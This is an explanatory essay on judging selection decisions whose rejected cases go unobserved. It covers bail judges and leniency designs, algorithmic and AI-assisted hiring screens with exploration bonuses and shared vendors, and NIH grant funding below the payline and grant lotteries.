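Picking the most lenient judge can also bring back the selection bias that random assignment removed. A judge who released 19 of 20 defendants may just have had easy cases. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár (2025), in *Leniency Designs*, describe a related problem in studies that use leniency to estimate the effect of a decision. If a judge has only 20 cases, each defendant's release decision makes up a twentieth of the judge's measured leniency, so the measure partly reflects the defendant. With many such judges, the estimate is biased towards a simple comparison of released and jailed people. The paper's remedy is to calculate the judge's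 leniency for each case from all the judge's other cases.

The second assumption is that judges see similar information that isn't in the files, such as how a defendant behaves in court, and use it about equally well. Contraction needs this assumption because Judge A jailed 100 people before the algorithm chose anyone, so the 90 failures result from both Judge A's choices and the algorithm's. If Judge A is unusually good at spotting the worst 100, the algorithm gets credit for that skill. Utah suits this method better than most courts because its judges made the first decision from paper files without a live hearing, and the researchers obtained the same files.

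Judges may also rank defendants differently, so a lenient judge may detain some people whom a strict judge would release. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* gives an example from negligence cases. Out of 1,000 people, 600 of them negligent, one judge finds 570 negligent and 20 careful people liable. Another finds 330 negligent and 180 careful people liable. The first judge finds more people liable overall (590 against 510) but far fewer careful people.

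Suppose that being found liable raises careful people's chance of later negligence from 10% to 20% and has no effect on negligent people. The first judge finds 160 fewer careful people liable than the second, so 16 fewer people are later negligent. The first judge also finds 80 more people liable overall, so a researcher comparing the two judges would wrongly conclude that liability makes people more careful.

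Judges also release defendants on different terms. In the New York City records that most of these studies use, researchers count a defendant as released whether he left without conditions or paid bail. Someone with $5,000 at stake has an extra reason to return to court, so two judges with the same release rate may have given their defendants different incentives.

### The New York City study

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues applied contraction to arrests in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained an algorithm on released defendants to predict who would miss court, based on age, current charge and criminal record. This was the risk that New York law required judges to consider.

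They then grouped judges into fifths by leniency. Compared with the most lenient fifth, the next fifth jailed 6.6 percentage points more defendants and had 9.9% fewer missed court dates. When the algorithm chose whom to jail among the defendants the most lenient fifth had released, it achieved the same reduction by jailing only 2.8 points more. When it jailed 6.6 points more, missed court dates fell by 20.1%. Judges released nearly half of the defendants the algorithm rated as the riskiest 1%, and 56% of those released missed court.

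The study is better known for larger figures from a simulation, which suggested that the algorithm could cut crime (in the main analysis, missed court dates) by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime. In that simulation the algorithm could release people whom judges had jailed, so the researchers had to estimate what those people would have done from released defendants with similar records. Contraction avoids that step, so I would trust the comparison of 2.8 points with 6.6 more than the simulation's figures. *Simple rules for complex decisions* similarly projected that a short checklist would release 84% of defendants, with 14% missing court, while judges released 69%, with 13% missing court.

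### Defendants whom no judge releases

Even in the example, contraction doesn't show how the algorithm would do if it chose freely among all of Judge A's 1,000 defendants. The algorithm would probably release some of the 100 whom Judge A jailed. The records would then give only a range for its failures, as they did for the school's new rule that picked applicants the school had rejected. That range may be too wide to show whether the algorithm does better than Judge B.

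Some defendants have no chance of release. De-Arteaga and colleagues give the example of New Hampshire, where people arrested for murder or for an alleged violation of a domestic violence protective order may be ineligible for release. They suggest that where experts almost always agree, with a chance of release below 5%, an algorithm should treat the experts' prediction as the outcome. That may produce a more sensible algorithm, but it can't test the experts' judgment in those cases because it assumes they are right.

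The alternative is to report a range for the share of defendants who would fail if everyone went free. Judge A's 180 failures put the minimum at 18%, and the maximum is 28%, which assumes all 100 jailed defendants would also have failed. Because judges see the same mix of people, the true share must lie within every judge's range. Judge B's range, 10.5% to 40.5%, contains Judge A's, so it adds nothing. But if a Judge C released 850 people and 190 failed, the minimum rises to 19%. Judge C released fewer people than Judge A and still had more failures, so the two must have ranked defendants differently, and that disagreement narrows the range.

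In *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* (2025; latest results in the March 2026 draft), Kolesár, Montiel Olea and Roth estimate misconduct rates from 595,186 New York cases, counting either a missed court date or a new arrest as misconduct. If judges had released everyone, between 32.3% and 43.5% of Black defendants and between 28.1% and 39.2% of white defendants would have committed misconduct. These ranges assume that cases were assigned to judges by chance and that judges affect misconduct only through release, but not that judges rank defendants alike.

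The same figures imply a range for the share of jailed defendants who would have committed misconduct if released. Among Black defendants, the range is 31% to 68%, compared with 33% of those released, so judges may have chosen very well or may have jailed people who were no riskier than those they released. Among white defendants, the range is 32% to 79%, compared with 27% of those released, so judges did at least somewhat better than chance, though sampling error makes even that uncertain.

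### Mistakes or preferences

A judge who jails people an algorithm would release may not be making a mistake. *Simple rules for complex decisions* found that judges released young defendants with four or more missed court dates about as often as older defendants with one. A judge may do this to keep young people out of jail, or because of something missing from the records, even though it looks careless.

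The economist Ashesh Rambachan devised a test that allows for both explanations. In his framework, described by the UChicago Crime Lab (2024), a judge decides for himself how bad each kind of error is, but predicts risk accurately from the records and some private information. Such a judge has a cut-off, and everyone he releases is less risky than everyone he jails. Researchers can check this by using lenient judges.

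Suppose a judge sees 100 defendants with four missed court dates and 100 of the same age with one. He releases half of each group, and 23 of the 50 released from the first group fail to return, compared with 8 of the 50 from the second. A more lenient judge releases 90 of 100 people like those in the second group, and 18 fail. Even if all 10 he jailed would have failed, the total would be 28 per 100. So at most 20 of the 50 people the first judge jailed from the second group would have failed, or 40%. He therefore released people who fail 46% of the time and jailed people who would fail at most 40% of the time, and the two choices can't both be right, whatever risk cut-off he uses or private information he has.

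Rambachan applied the test to 758,027 New York decisions and found that at least 32% of judges failed it, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. The test assumes that some characteristics matter to judges only because they predict risk. If the two groups also differed in age, a deliberate preference for the young could explain the result. An algorithm would not necessarily do better than a judge who fails the test, since it could make other mistakes.

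### How a biased decision can reverse the evidence

When a judge is biased, the missing outcomes can make the evidence point the wrong way. Suppose 1,000 white and 1,000 Black defendants have identical records. In each group, half seem reliable in court, and 10% of these would fail to return. The other half seem unreliable, and 40% of these would fail to return. The true failure rate is 25% for both groups, but the files do not record how reliable each defendant seemed. A biased judge releases all the white defendants but only the Black defendants who seem reliable.

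| How the analyst treats jailed defendants | White failure rate | Black failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| True rate if everyone went free | 25% | 25% |
| Leave them out | 25% | 10% |
| Count them as returning to court | 25% | 5% |
| Count them as failing to return | 25% | 55% |

An algorithm trained on the released defendants, with race among its inputs, would rate Black defendants as much safer and favour them. Rambachan and Roth (2020) call this bias reversal in *Bias In, Bias Out*. They studied police searches and found that the more biased officers are against Black pedestrians, the fewer of them an algorithm trained on search results would choose to search. The reversal depends on the decision-maker using information that is missing from the files. If the judge used only what the files contain, the released defendants would be representative of jailed defendants with the same record, and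 the reversal would disappear.

The last row of the table has the opposite effect, and an algorithm trained on it would inherit the judge's bias, as would one trained to imitate the judge's decisions. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) calls it questionable for prediction to fill in the missing outcomes by assuming that all defendants would return or that all would fail to, but says the two assumptions may be useful as the ends of a range. Here that range is 5% to 55% for Black defendants, which includes the true figure of 25% but is too wide to be very informative. A second judge who released everyone would have revealed the true figure.

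In New York City, 32.9% of released Black defendants committed misconduct, compared with 26.9% of released white defendants. These figures alone could give the impression that judges were more lenient toward Black defendants. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021) used differences between judges to compare people with the same potential for misconduct. They plotted the misconduct rate among each judge's released defendants against the judge's release rate, then extended the curve to estimate the misconduct rate if a judge released everyone.

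A straight-line fit gives an overall misconduct rate of 40.0% for Black defendants and 33.5% for white ones. On these estimates, judges released 78% of Black and 84% of white defendants who would have stayed out of trouble, and 57% and 61% of those who would not have. Averaged over these two kinds of defendant, the gap between Black and white release rates is 5.4 percentage points, out of a total gap of 6.8. Other curves give 4.3 and 4.8 points, and Arnold and colleagues estimate that about two-thirds of the total gap remains after allowing for risk.

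No judge releases everyone, so estimating what would happen under full release requires extrapolation, and the result can depend on the curve used. Kolesár and colleagues dropped the curves and used only the ranges. They found a gap of between 4.0 and 8.2 points, with a 95% interval from 1.0 to 9.6. The conclusion that judges treated Black defendants more harshly than equally risky white ones therefore doesn't depend on the shape of a curve, though it does depend on the measure of misconduct, which includes arrests. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same behaviour, the records overstate Black defendants' risk, and the real gap is larger.

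### Lenient judges compared with a random draw

Lenient judges' decisions are a good substitute for random release when a court is considering marginal defendants. The defendants affected by a small change in the release rule are those whom a lenient judge would release and a strict one would jail. The court can see how they behave after release without exposing anyone to extra risk.

Even then, the answer depends on which judges make the decisions. Kolesár and colleagues compared two ways of raising New York's release rate to that of the most lenient tenth of judges. If the court sent every case to those judges, about 53% of the additional Black defendants released would commit misconduct, a figure that can be calculated directly from the records. If it instead told the other judges to release as many people, that share could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, because they might choose people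 whom no judge has ever released.

To narrow that range, the researchers used evidence from a criminal appeal court in São Paulo, where several judges rule on each case and seldom disagree. On that basis they assumed that the stricter judges would refuse only 2.5% of the Black defendants whom the lenient ones released, which reduced the range to between 45% and 58%. However, Brazilian appeal judges who sit together may agree much more often than New York judges making a first decision alone.

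The difference from a random draw is larger for defendants far from the margin. The range for the overall misconduct rate of Black defendants in New York is 11 percentage points wide after 310,588 cases, and more cases would not close it, because the width comes from people whom nobody released. If the courts had released 1,500 of the roughly 94,000 jailed Black defendants at random, fewer than 2%, they would have known the rate to within about 0.8 points either way. The researchers' range implies that between about 460 and 1,020 of those 1,500 would have missed court or been arrested again. The draw would also have kept 1,500 unconvicted people out of jail, perhaps a third to two-thirds of whom would have come to court and not been arrested again.

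Legislatures and court administrators can sometimes come closer to random release than judges can. Kentucky introduced a programme that automatically releases defendants who meet certain conditions. Judges do not decide who is released within that group, as in a holdout group, so the court sees the outcomes of people whom some judges would have jailed. But administrators write the conditions to exclude the defendants they fear most, so the court still does not see what would happen if it released the defendants every judge would jail.

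## Hiring: interviewing applicants the screeners would turn down

An employer can test its screening more easily than a bank or a court can, because it hires in stages. A recruiter or a computer program rejects most applicants at the first stage, after reviewing their applications. The employer can test that stage by interviewing some of the rejected applicants, without having to hire them. This takes only a few hours of staff time.

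Li, Raymond and Bergman (2020), in *Hiring as Exploration*, studied one of the 500 largest companies in the United States, which had never run such a test. Between January 2016 and April 2019, the company received 88,666 applications for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. Its recruiters read the online applications without meeting the applicants and rejected 95% of them. About one in ten of those interviewed were hired. A thousand applications therefore led to about 50 interviews and five hires, and the company did not know how the other 950 people would have done in an interview.

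The researchers used the applications from before 2018 to build two screening algorithms, then backtested them on the 39,947 that arrived later. The first algorithm predicts an applicant's chance of being hired if interviewed, using data on the 2,617 earlier applicants the company had interviewed. The second makes the same prediction and adds a bonus for applicants unlike those the company had interviewed. In the backtest, each algorithm selected as many applicants to interview as the recruiters had. The researchers also tried a version of the first algorithm with quotas for race and gender.

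### The exploration bonus

The bonus depends on how little the company knows about people like the applicant. The full formula combines many characteristics, such as education, work history, race and gender, but with a single yes-or-no characteristic it reduces to

bonus = 1.96 × √((x − m)² / (n × m × (1 − m)))

where x is 1 if the applicant has the characteristic and 0 if not, n is the number of people already interviewed, and m is the share of them who had it. Suppose the company has interviewed 2,617 people, of whom 26 had studied theatre. A theatre graduate gets a bonus of 0.38, and anyone else gets less than 0.01.

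If the algorithm predicts a 5% chance that the theatre graduate will be hired, the graduate's total score is 0.43, higher than that of a more familiar applicant with a predicted chance of 25%. Suppose the company then interviews 100 more theatre graduates and hires about 5% of them. The prediction stays at 5%, but the bonus falls to 0.17, so theatre graduates now score 0.22, below the familiar applicant. If the company had hired 30% of them, the prediction would have risen and theatre graduates would have kept getting interviews.

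This trades short-term losses for information, as a lender does when it tries out a new type of borrower. Unlike random acceptance, it passes over applicants of a familiar kind with low predicted scores. They get almost no bonus and no interview, so the employer can't discover that a particular one would have been excellent. It also doesn't give each rejected applicant a known chance of an interview, which an employer needs in order to estimate the success rate of the whole rejected pool.

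### Estimating hires among people nobody interviewed

| Who chooses the interviewees | Black or Hispanic | Women | Estimated hires per 100 interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's recruiters | 9% | 34% | 10 |
| Prediction only | 4% | 41% | 32 |
| Prediction plus exploration bonus | 24% | 38% | 27 |

The first row comes from the company's records. The hiring figures in the other two rows are estimates, because many of the people the algorithms chose never had an interview. Li and colleagues checked the comparison in three ways.

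They first looked only at people the company had interviewed. They trained a model to imitate the recruiters and used it to rank the interviewees. Those ranked higher were no more likely to be hired, and if anything slightly less likely. When the model and the first algorithm disagreed, the company had hired 5% to 8% of the people the model ranked higher and 17% to 20% of those the algorithm ranked higher. This is weak evidence against the recruiters, because a good screen can look useless among the people it let through, as happens with university admissions tests through the compensatory selection effect.

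The second method, which produced the figures in the table, is inverse probability weighting. It uses the applicants whom recruiters interviewed to represent similar applicants whom they did not. In a designed draw the employer sets each applicant's chance of an interview, but here the researchers had to estimate it from the recruiters' behaviour. The method also assumes that when two applicants had the same recorded characteristics, the recruiters saw nothing else that mattered. This is more plausible here than for a judge or an interview panel, because the recruiters worked from standardised online forms. But they could still see details that the researchers had simplified, such as the name of a university where the researchers used its rank.

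The third method used differences in leniency between recruiters, who were randomly assigned applications. Applicants whom strict recruiters selected for interviews did no better in them than those whom lenient recruiters selected. So there was no sign that recruiters were spotting weak applicants using information missing from the data. Among applicants who got an interview only because they were assigned a lenient recruiter, those with high algorithm scores were more likely to be hired.

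Together, the three methods give good evidence that the recruiters chose badly, but the evidence for exploration is less complete. The exploring algorithm could update itself only with outcomes for people the recruiters had also interviewed. If it selected 50 theatre graduates and the recruiters had interviewed five of them, it could learn only from those five. Over the 16 months of the backtest, neither algorithm showed any sign of learning, and the difference in hires between them was within the margin of error. The researchers therefore ran a simulation in which one group of applicants improved until the company would have hired all of them. The exploring algorithm detected the improvement much sooner than the prediction-only algorithm, especially in groups that the latter rarely chose.

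When the exploring algorithm was not given race, ethnicity and gender, the Black and Hispanic share of the applicants it chose fell from 24% to 14%, while the Asian share rose from 43% to 63%. Most applicants were Asian, so being Asian had made a person look familiar. Without that information, many Asian applicants looked unfamiliar because of their less common schools and jobs. The quota version produced only about 10 hires per 100 interviews, no better than the recruiters. Li and colleagues think this is because it had to choose about one Black or Hispanic person from every 100 applicants, whether those 100 included several strong Black or Hispanic applicants or none.

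### When recruiters are inconsistent

A company that has never deliberately sampled its rejected applicants may still have let in some people it would usually reject, because its recruiters are inconsistent. Cowgill (2020) argues in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* that this inconsistency helps a learning algorithm by adding such people to its data. If every recruiter always rejects graduates of small colleges, the company's records contain none of them, and an algorithm trained on those records can't learn that some are excellent. If recruiters are erratic, a few get through, and the algorithm can learn from how they did. On this theory, an algorithm can remove a bias only if the people who produced its data were inconsistent enough; otherwise it will repeat or worsen the bias.

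Cowgill tested the theory in a field experiment with a résumé-screening model. *Better Together* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model selected better than human reviewers did and gave more interviews to candidates with unconventional backgrounds. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) adds that letting the model override people affected how often candidates accepted offers and how productive they were at work, an outcome few hiring studies measure. The experiment showed what happened to applicants whom the model selected and the reviewers would have turned down, but not to those whom both would have rejected.

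### An AI interviewer for everyone

Jabarian and Henkel tested different ways of interviewing applicants at PSG Global Solutions, a company that recruits customer service staff in the Philippines for American and European clients. Between March and June 2025 the company received 70,884 applications. It screened out about 5% of them, some because the applicants had given too little detail online, and randomly assigned the other 67,056 to three groups. An AI voice agent interviewed 60% by phone, a human recruiter interviewed 20%, and the remaining 20% could choose between the two. In all three groups, everyone who finished the interview then took a language and reasoning test, and a human recruiter decided whether to offer them a job.

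| For every 1,000 applicants | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Job offers | 87 | 97 |
| Started the job | 56 | 66 |
| Still in the job after a month | 46 | 54 |

Applicants refused to keep talking to the AI in about 5% of its interviews, and the software failed in another 7%. Both sets of applicants still count in the AI group, just as the South Africans who were chosen for a loan but never received one still counted in the loan group.

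Lower standards alone do not seem to explain the extra offers. Recruiters knew which interviews the AI had led and gave them higher scores, so they may have judged those interviews more generously than their own. But if that were the only reason for the extra offers, a smaller share of offers should have led to a month's work. The share was 56% with the AI and 53% with human interviewers, a difference that could be due to chance. In a revised version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) also report that the people hired after AI interviews were no less productive. After the study ended, Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory post at the company.

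Transcripts suggest that the AI did better because it covered more topics. It covered at least ten of the 14 possible topics in half of its interviews, while human recruiters did so in a quarter of theirs. This was partly because recruiters often ended an interview early when the applicant failed a requirement.

Because nearly everyone got an interview, this trial produced far more information about weak-looking applicants than a résumé screen would. But the company made offers to 6,319 applicants, and the trial can't show how many of the roughly 60,700 others, whom it turned down or lost touch with, would have been good employees. Clients kept needing staff, so recruiters offered a job to anyone they thought good enough. The company might well have set its standard too high, then, as the South African lender had. If it had offered jobs to 500 people chosen at random from those who finished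 the interview and test but got no offer, it would have known in a few months, to within about 4 percentage points, what share of that group would have stayed for a month.

### Showing recruiters a report on the applicant

Aka and colleagues tested AI interviews at an earlier stage, where the interviews supplemented résumés rather than replacing human interviewers. Two of the researchers are affiliated with micro1, the recruitment platform that built the system. Applicants spend 30 to 40 minutes answering an AI's questions about their skills, and the recruiter receives a report with ratings.

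In the first experiment, 4,323 people applied for four kinds of engineering job and 1,108 completed the AI interview. The researchers randomly divided those who completed it between recruiters who saw the report as well as the résumé and recruiters who saw only the résumé and an automatic score based on it. The recruiters shortlisted 140 people for a final interview with a hiring manager, who did not know which group each person came from. Of the candidates shortlisted with the report, 46% passed, compared with 29% of those shortlisted without it. The 95% interval for the difference is about 1 to 34 percentage points.

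Recruiters who had the report chose people with weaker résumés and stronger demonstrated skills, so the hiring manager met some candidates whom a résumé screen would probably have dropped. The other 968 people who had completed the AI interview and the 3,215 who had not never reached the hiring manager.

The second experiment tested the whole process on 34,493 applicants for one junior job. Recruiters shortlisted 35 people from each group. Of these, 19 passed from the group asked to take the AI interview and 12 from the other group. This difference could easily be due to chance, although it becomes statistically significant after adjusting for the candidates' characteristics. The AI group was nearly three times as large, and the best 35 of a large group tend to be better than the best 35 of a small one, even if recruiters choose equally well from both. In one of the researchers' simulations,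 this effect alone produced a difference of 4.5 points.

Three-quarters of the people asked to take the AI interview did not complete it. Recruiters could still have shortlisted them but in practice ignored them, so the interview in effect created a new group of rejected applicants. These applicants may not have been the weakest. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, tested recorded interviews that an AI assessed. Aka and colleagues report that these interviews cut the number of applicants who continued by about half, with the largest effect on women and the best-qualified applicants.

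Five months after the second experiment, the researchers checked the LinkedIn profiles of 3,641 applicants, including everyone shortlisted and those with the best résumé scores. This gave them some information about rejected applicants, because people post their new jobs there whoever hires them. In the AI group, 16% of those who had skipped the interview had a new job, compared with 21% of those who failed it, 23% of those who passed, and 41% of those shortlisted. People who failed the interview were more likely to have a new job than people who skipped it, which suggests that completing it was partly a sign of how hard someone was looking for work. The 41% may include people whom this employer hired, and getting a new job is only weak evidence of how well someone would have done in this one.

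### What an offer measures

In most of these studies, an applicant counts as a success if the employer's own interviewers approve. Suppose half of all applicants are confident talkers and half are quiet, and half of each group would do the job well. Interviewers hire 30% of the confident people and 10% of the quiet ones, regardless of how well they would do the job. Choosing whom to interview at random gives 20 hires per 100 interviews. A screening algorithm that learns to pick confident talkers gives 30, which looks like a 50% improvement, but half of the new employees are good at their jobs in both cases.

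A random sample of rejected applicants would not remove this problem if the employer judged them only by their interviews. The employer would learn how many rejected applicants could have impressed the interviewers, but to learn how many could have done the job, it would have to hire some of them regardless of how they interviewed.

The company that Li and colleagues studied had performance ratings for only 296 of the nearly 49,000 people who applied before 2018. Among employees with such data, those whose applications resembled the recruiters' usual choices were, if anything, less likely to earn a top rating or a promotion, while those with high algorithm scores tended to do slightly better. This is only mildly reassuring, because these employees had already passed the recruiters' screening and the interviews, so their ratings are subject to range restriction and leave out everyone the company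 turned down.

Hiring also depends on the applicant accepting the offer, so an algorithm can raise the number of hires by avoiding people who are likely to get better offers elsewhere. Those people may be the strongest applicants. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with job offers as the outcome and found much the same pattern.

Hires per interview is still a useful measure for a firm that trusts its interviewers and wants to save their time. The company hired about 230 people from 2,275 interviews in the test period, or 10 per 100. At 27 per 100, it could have hired as many from about 840 interviews. But hires per interview is the wrong measure for a firm that suspects its interviewers share the recruiters' blind spots.

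### Comparing two screeners

A trial that compares two screening methods also shows less than a random draw would. Suppose 1,000 people apply and a recruiter and an algorithm each choose 50 to interview, with 20 people on both lists. Five of the recruiter's choices and 15 of the algorithm's pass the interview, so the algorithm is clearly better. The employer has interviewed 80 people, of whom 17 passed, but doesn't know how many of the other 920 would have passed.

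If 2% of those 920 would have passed, a lottery for 50 interviews would have found about two good candidates, and both methods work. If 25% would have passed, a lottery would have found about 12, so the recruiter is much worse than chance and the algorithm is only slightly better than chance. The results of the trial would be identical in both cases. Interviewing 50 of the 920 at random would distinguish them, because about one would pass in the first case and about 12 in the second. The employer could also use those results to backtest later algorithms, as Stripe did with the payments it released.

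Like such a trial, Li and colleagues' evidence from lenient recruiters covers only applicants whom recruiters disagreed about.

### What employers and the law check

An employer could audit an AI screener much as Stripe audited its fraud filter, by interviewing a random sample of the applicants the screener rejects and comparing their pass rate with that of the applicants it recommends. The employer would not tell the interviewers which applicants the screener had rejected.

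There is little sign that employers do this. Most large employers use software to filter or rank applicants, but Li and colleagues found no firm that used exploration in hiring in the industry surveys they reviewed. Two studies described in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) found that adding a human check after an AI rejection improved applicants' reactions to the organisation. But this check doesn't show the employer how a rejected applicant would have done, because the manager is only making a second prediction from the same application.

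The main legal rules concern discrimination. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) discusses three of them, and by its account none requires employers to find out how rejected applicants would have performed. Under Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act, regulators check whether any group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the rate for the most successful group. New York City's Local Law 144 provides for independent bias audits of hiring algorithms based on similar ratios, but it has had limited effect because employers can decide for themselves whether it applies. The European Union's AI Act treats hiring systems as high-risk. Its duties for such systems were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment has postponed them to December 2027 at the earliest, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (The National Law Review, July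 2026).

An employer can calculate the American ratios from its decisions alone. A screener that chose applicants at random would pass the test, and so would one that rejected the best people in every group equally often. The ratios can also hide discrimination if an auditor pools too many jobs. Bommasani and colleagues studied the hiring algorithms of one company, pymetrics, which recommended 52.5% of applications from Black people and 58.3% of those from white people, well within the four-fifths rule. When they examined each job separately, about 11% of the jobs failed the test for Black applicants.

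### One vendor, many employers

When employers screen independently, a good candidate whom one employer wrongly rejects may pass another's screen. If each employer wrongly rejects 20% of good candidates and the employers' mistakes are unrelated, the chance that five employers all reject the same good candidate is about 1 in 3,000. If all five rely on the same score, the chance is 1 in 5.

Pymetrics came close to supplying such a score. Applicants played online games meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks and speed of thinking. The company reused the results for any other job they applied for through it in the next 330 days, so an applicant who misunderstood a game carried the bad result into all of those applications. Pymetrics had 555 models for 1,746 jobs, and many jobs shared a model. It trained each model to distinguish at least 50 of an employer's current staff, who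 served as examples of success, from random people in its database. Because the employer had already accepted those staff, the model had little chance to learn about good candidates of a kind that the employer had always turned down.

Bommasani and colleagues analysed 4.2 million applications that 3.4 million people made to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. The models recommended against about 42% of applications, which the researchers count as rejections because employers with thousands of applicants rarely look further. Of the people who applied for four jobs, 10% were rejected for all four. If every job rejected 42% of applicants independently, the figure would be about 3%. The researchers still found more repeated rejection than chance would produce after allowing for differences in rejection rates between jobs. Among people who applied for ten jobs, 4% were recommended for none.

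Repeated rejection doesn't prove that the models made mistakes. Some people are weaker candidates for most jobs, and careful, independent employers would also reject them repeatedly. The researchers had no measure of how good the applicants were. They compared their results with an earlier study in which economists sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large companies and found repeated rejection no more common than expected by chance. But the economists had designed those applications to be about equally appealing, so there were hardly any weaker ones to reject repeatedly. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of a shared vendor from the effect of real differences between people.

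A simulation gives better evidence that where people applied also mattered. Pymetrics scored 939 randomly chosen applicants with 495 of its models, and every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them. But the models' recommendations overlapped enough that a person applying to a plausible range of jobs would need 25 applications to have a 99.9% chance of at least one recommendation, compared with 10 if the recommendations had been independent.

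Employers that share a vendor also lose some of the evidence that would expose a mistake. If one employer rejects someone whom another hires, the second employer's records show how that person performed, but there is no such record if the same score leads both to reject the person. The vendor is well placed to fill this gap because it handles applications for all of its clients. Recommending a random 1% of the applications its models would reject would have produced about 17,500 cases in these data. The employers would then have to interview those applicants without knowing which ones had been chosen at random, and tell the vendor how they did.

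## Research grants: lotteries and extra money for proposals ranked too low

Most research funders ask other scientists to judge grant proposals, a process called peer review. At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, reviewers score each proposal from 1 (exceptional) to 9 (poor). Each NIH institute then sets a payline, the rank at which its money runs out, and rejects proposals ranked below it.

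The score should predict how much a project will contribute to science. Funders usually check it against the project's papers and their citations, but they can do this only for projects they funded. Researchers often abandon a rejected proposal or rewrite it heavily, as Mutz, Wolbring and Daniel (2023) point out in *Sollten Förderentscheidungen partiell durch Lotterien ersetzt werden?*, a German article on grant lotteries.

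*Prior publication productivity, grant percentile ranking, and topic-normalized citation impact* (Kaltman, Evans and colleagues, 2014) cites an early study of NIH-funded heart research grants that found no association between a proposal's rank and the citations its papers received. *Predicting Productivity Returns on Investment*, an analysis of 6,873 such grants, found a modest association. Oli Preston, an evaluation officer at the British Heart Foundation, argued in 2016 that reviewers can tell good proposals from bad ones but can't predict which of the good ones will do best. Studies of funded grants are weak evidence for this because they leave out most low-ranked proposals, a problem called range restriction.

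Mutz and colleagues report that in data from the Austrian Science Fund, the correlation between review scores and research output was 0.26 among funded proposals. The correlation rose to 0.49 when statisticians included estimates of the rejected proposals' missing output. The standard correction would give the same increase if scores were about twice as spread out among all applicants as among funded ones. But the estimates are guesses, like a lender's guesses about how rejected applicants would have repaid. To test the reviewers, a funder has to pay for some of the proposals they ranked too low for funding.

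### Stimulus money for proposals below the payline

In February 2009 the US Congress passed a stimulus package that gave the NIH $10.4 billion to spend within two years, on top of its annual budget of $25–30 billion. The NIH spent $1.73 billion of this on proposals that had earned good scores but missed the cutoff for regular funding. The researchers had applied before anyone knew about the money, so it could not have influenced who applied or what they proposed.

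Park, Lee and Kim (2014), in *Project Selection in NIH*, compared 2,790 of these stimulus projects with 9,866 regular projects that had answered the same calls for proposals. Both groups were funded, so comparing their results tests how well the NIH had chosen. To compare citations, they used each project's most-cited paper.

| Outcome | Stimulus projects compared with regular ones |
|---|---|
| Citations | 9.9% fewer |
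| Citations per dollar | 13.8% fewer |
| Papers | 4.7% fewer (could be chance) |
| Had a paper among the 5% most cited | 4.0% against 6.2% |
| Published nothing | No significant difference |

All rows except the last leave out projects that had published nothing. Stimulus projects typically started later, which gave them less time to publish, but the gap in citations grew to about 14% when the researchers compared only projects that had started in the same five months. The gap came mainly from the R01, the NIH's standard research grant. Among small grants for exploratory work, the two groups received about as many citations per dollar. Park and colleagues suggest that early ideas are harder to judge, or that the NIH deliberately picks uncertain ones for these grants.

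The NIH had therefore ranked its standard proposals in roughly the right order, but the results do not show how well it ranked proposals close to the payline, because the regular group included the best proposals, which raised its average. Park and colleagues acknowledge that it would have been better to compare the lowest-ranked proposals above the payline with the highest-ranked ones below it, but they didn't have the scores.

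The results also don't cover most of the rejected pool. The NIH's heart institute, the NHLBI, planned to use stimulus money for standard proposals ranked between the top 15% and the top 25%, extending the limit to 35% for early-career scientists. It also wanted projects that could make significant advances in two years. So the NIH accepted only proposals near the cutoff, and its staff chose among them.

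The two groups also got grants of different lengths. About 97% of the stimulus projects were due to end within two years, compared with 35% of the regular ones, so weaker results from the stimulus projects could come from weaker proposals or from shorter grants.

When Park and colleagues adjusted for features of the projects and the researchers, the difference in citations disappeared. They infer that the NIH may use these features to spot good proposals. The most important feature was team size, which they measured by counting the authors on a project's papers. A project that publishes more papers will usually list more authors, so adjusting for team size partly removes the outcome they were trying to explain.

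Danthi, Wu and colleagues (2015) reached a different conclusion in *Citation impact of NHLBI R01 grants*, which covered only the heart institute. They compared 165 standard grants funded only because of the stimulus with 458 regular ones. The stimulus grants produced about 6.0 papers each and the regular ones 8.5, but the regular grants cost more (a median of $1.87 million against $1.03 million). Citation impact per million dollars was about the same.

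The disagreement probably comes from how the researchers counted costs. Park and colleagues give an average of $364,000 for a regular project, which is so far below $1.87 million that it seems to cover a single year. Dividing several years of papers by one year's cost makes longer grants look more productive per dollar, and most of the longer grants were regular ones. But equal output per dollar doesn't prove that the proposals were equally good. If the first dollars of a grant produce more than the last, small grants will look efficient even when the proposals are weaker.

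The stimulus also paid for 19 extra NIH awards to small health companies. According to a summary by Conor Gowder, the 479 regular winners did about as well as those 19 or only slightly better. With 19 companies, one success changes the success rate by about five percentage points, so the study could have missed a large difference.

### Testing the money and testing the jury

Some funders now choose some of their projects by partial lottery, in which reviewers remove the weak proposals and the funder draws winners at random from the rest. Although this resembles the random acceptance described in earlier sections, whether it tests the reviewers depends on which groups the funder compares.

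Suppose a jury finds 100 proposals worth funding. The funder funds the jury's 20 favourites and another 20 drawn by lot from the remaining 80. A few years later, 14 of the jury's 20 projects and 12 of the 20 drawn by lot have led to an important paper. Of the 60 researchers who got nothing, 27 have written such a paper with other money.

The projects drawn by lottery succeeded 60% of the time and the unfunded ones 45%. Chance alone decided which of these projects got money, so the 15-point difference is the effect of funding. The jury's picks succeeded 70% of the time, 10 points more than the projects drawn by lottery. Both groups were funded, so this difference measures the jury's judgement. The 25-point difference between the jury's picks and the unfunded projects combines the two effects.

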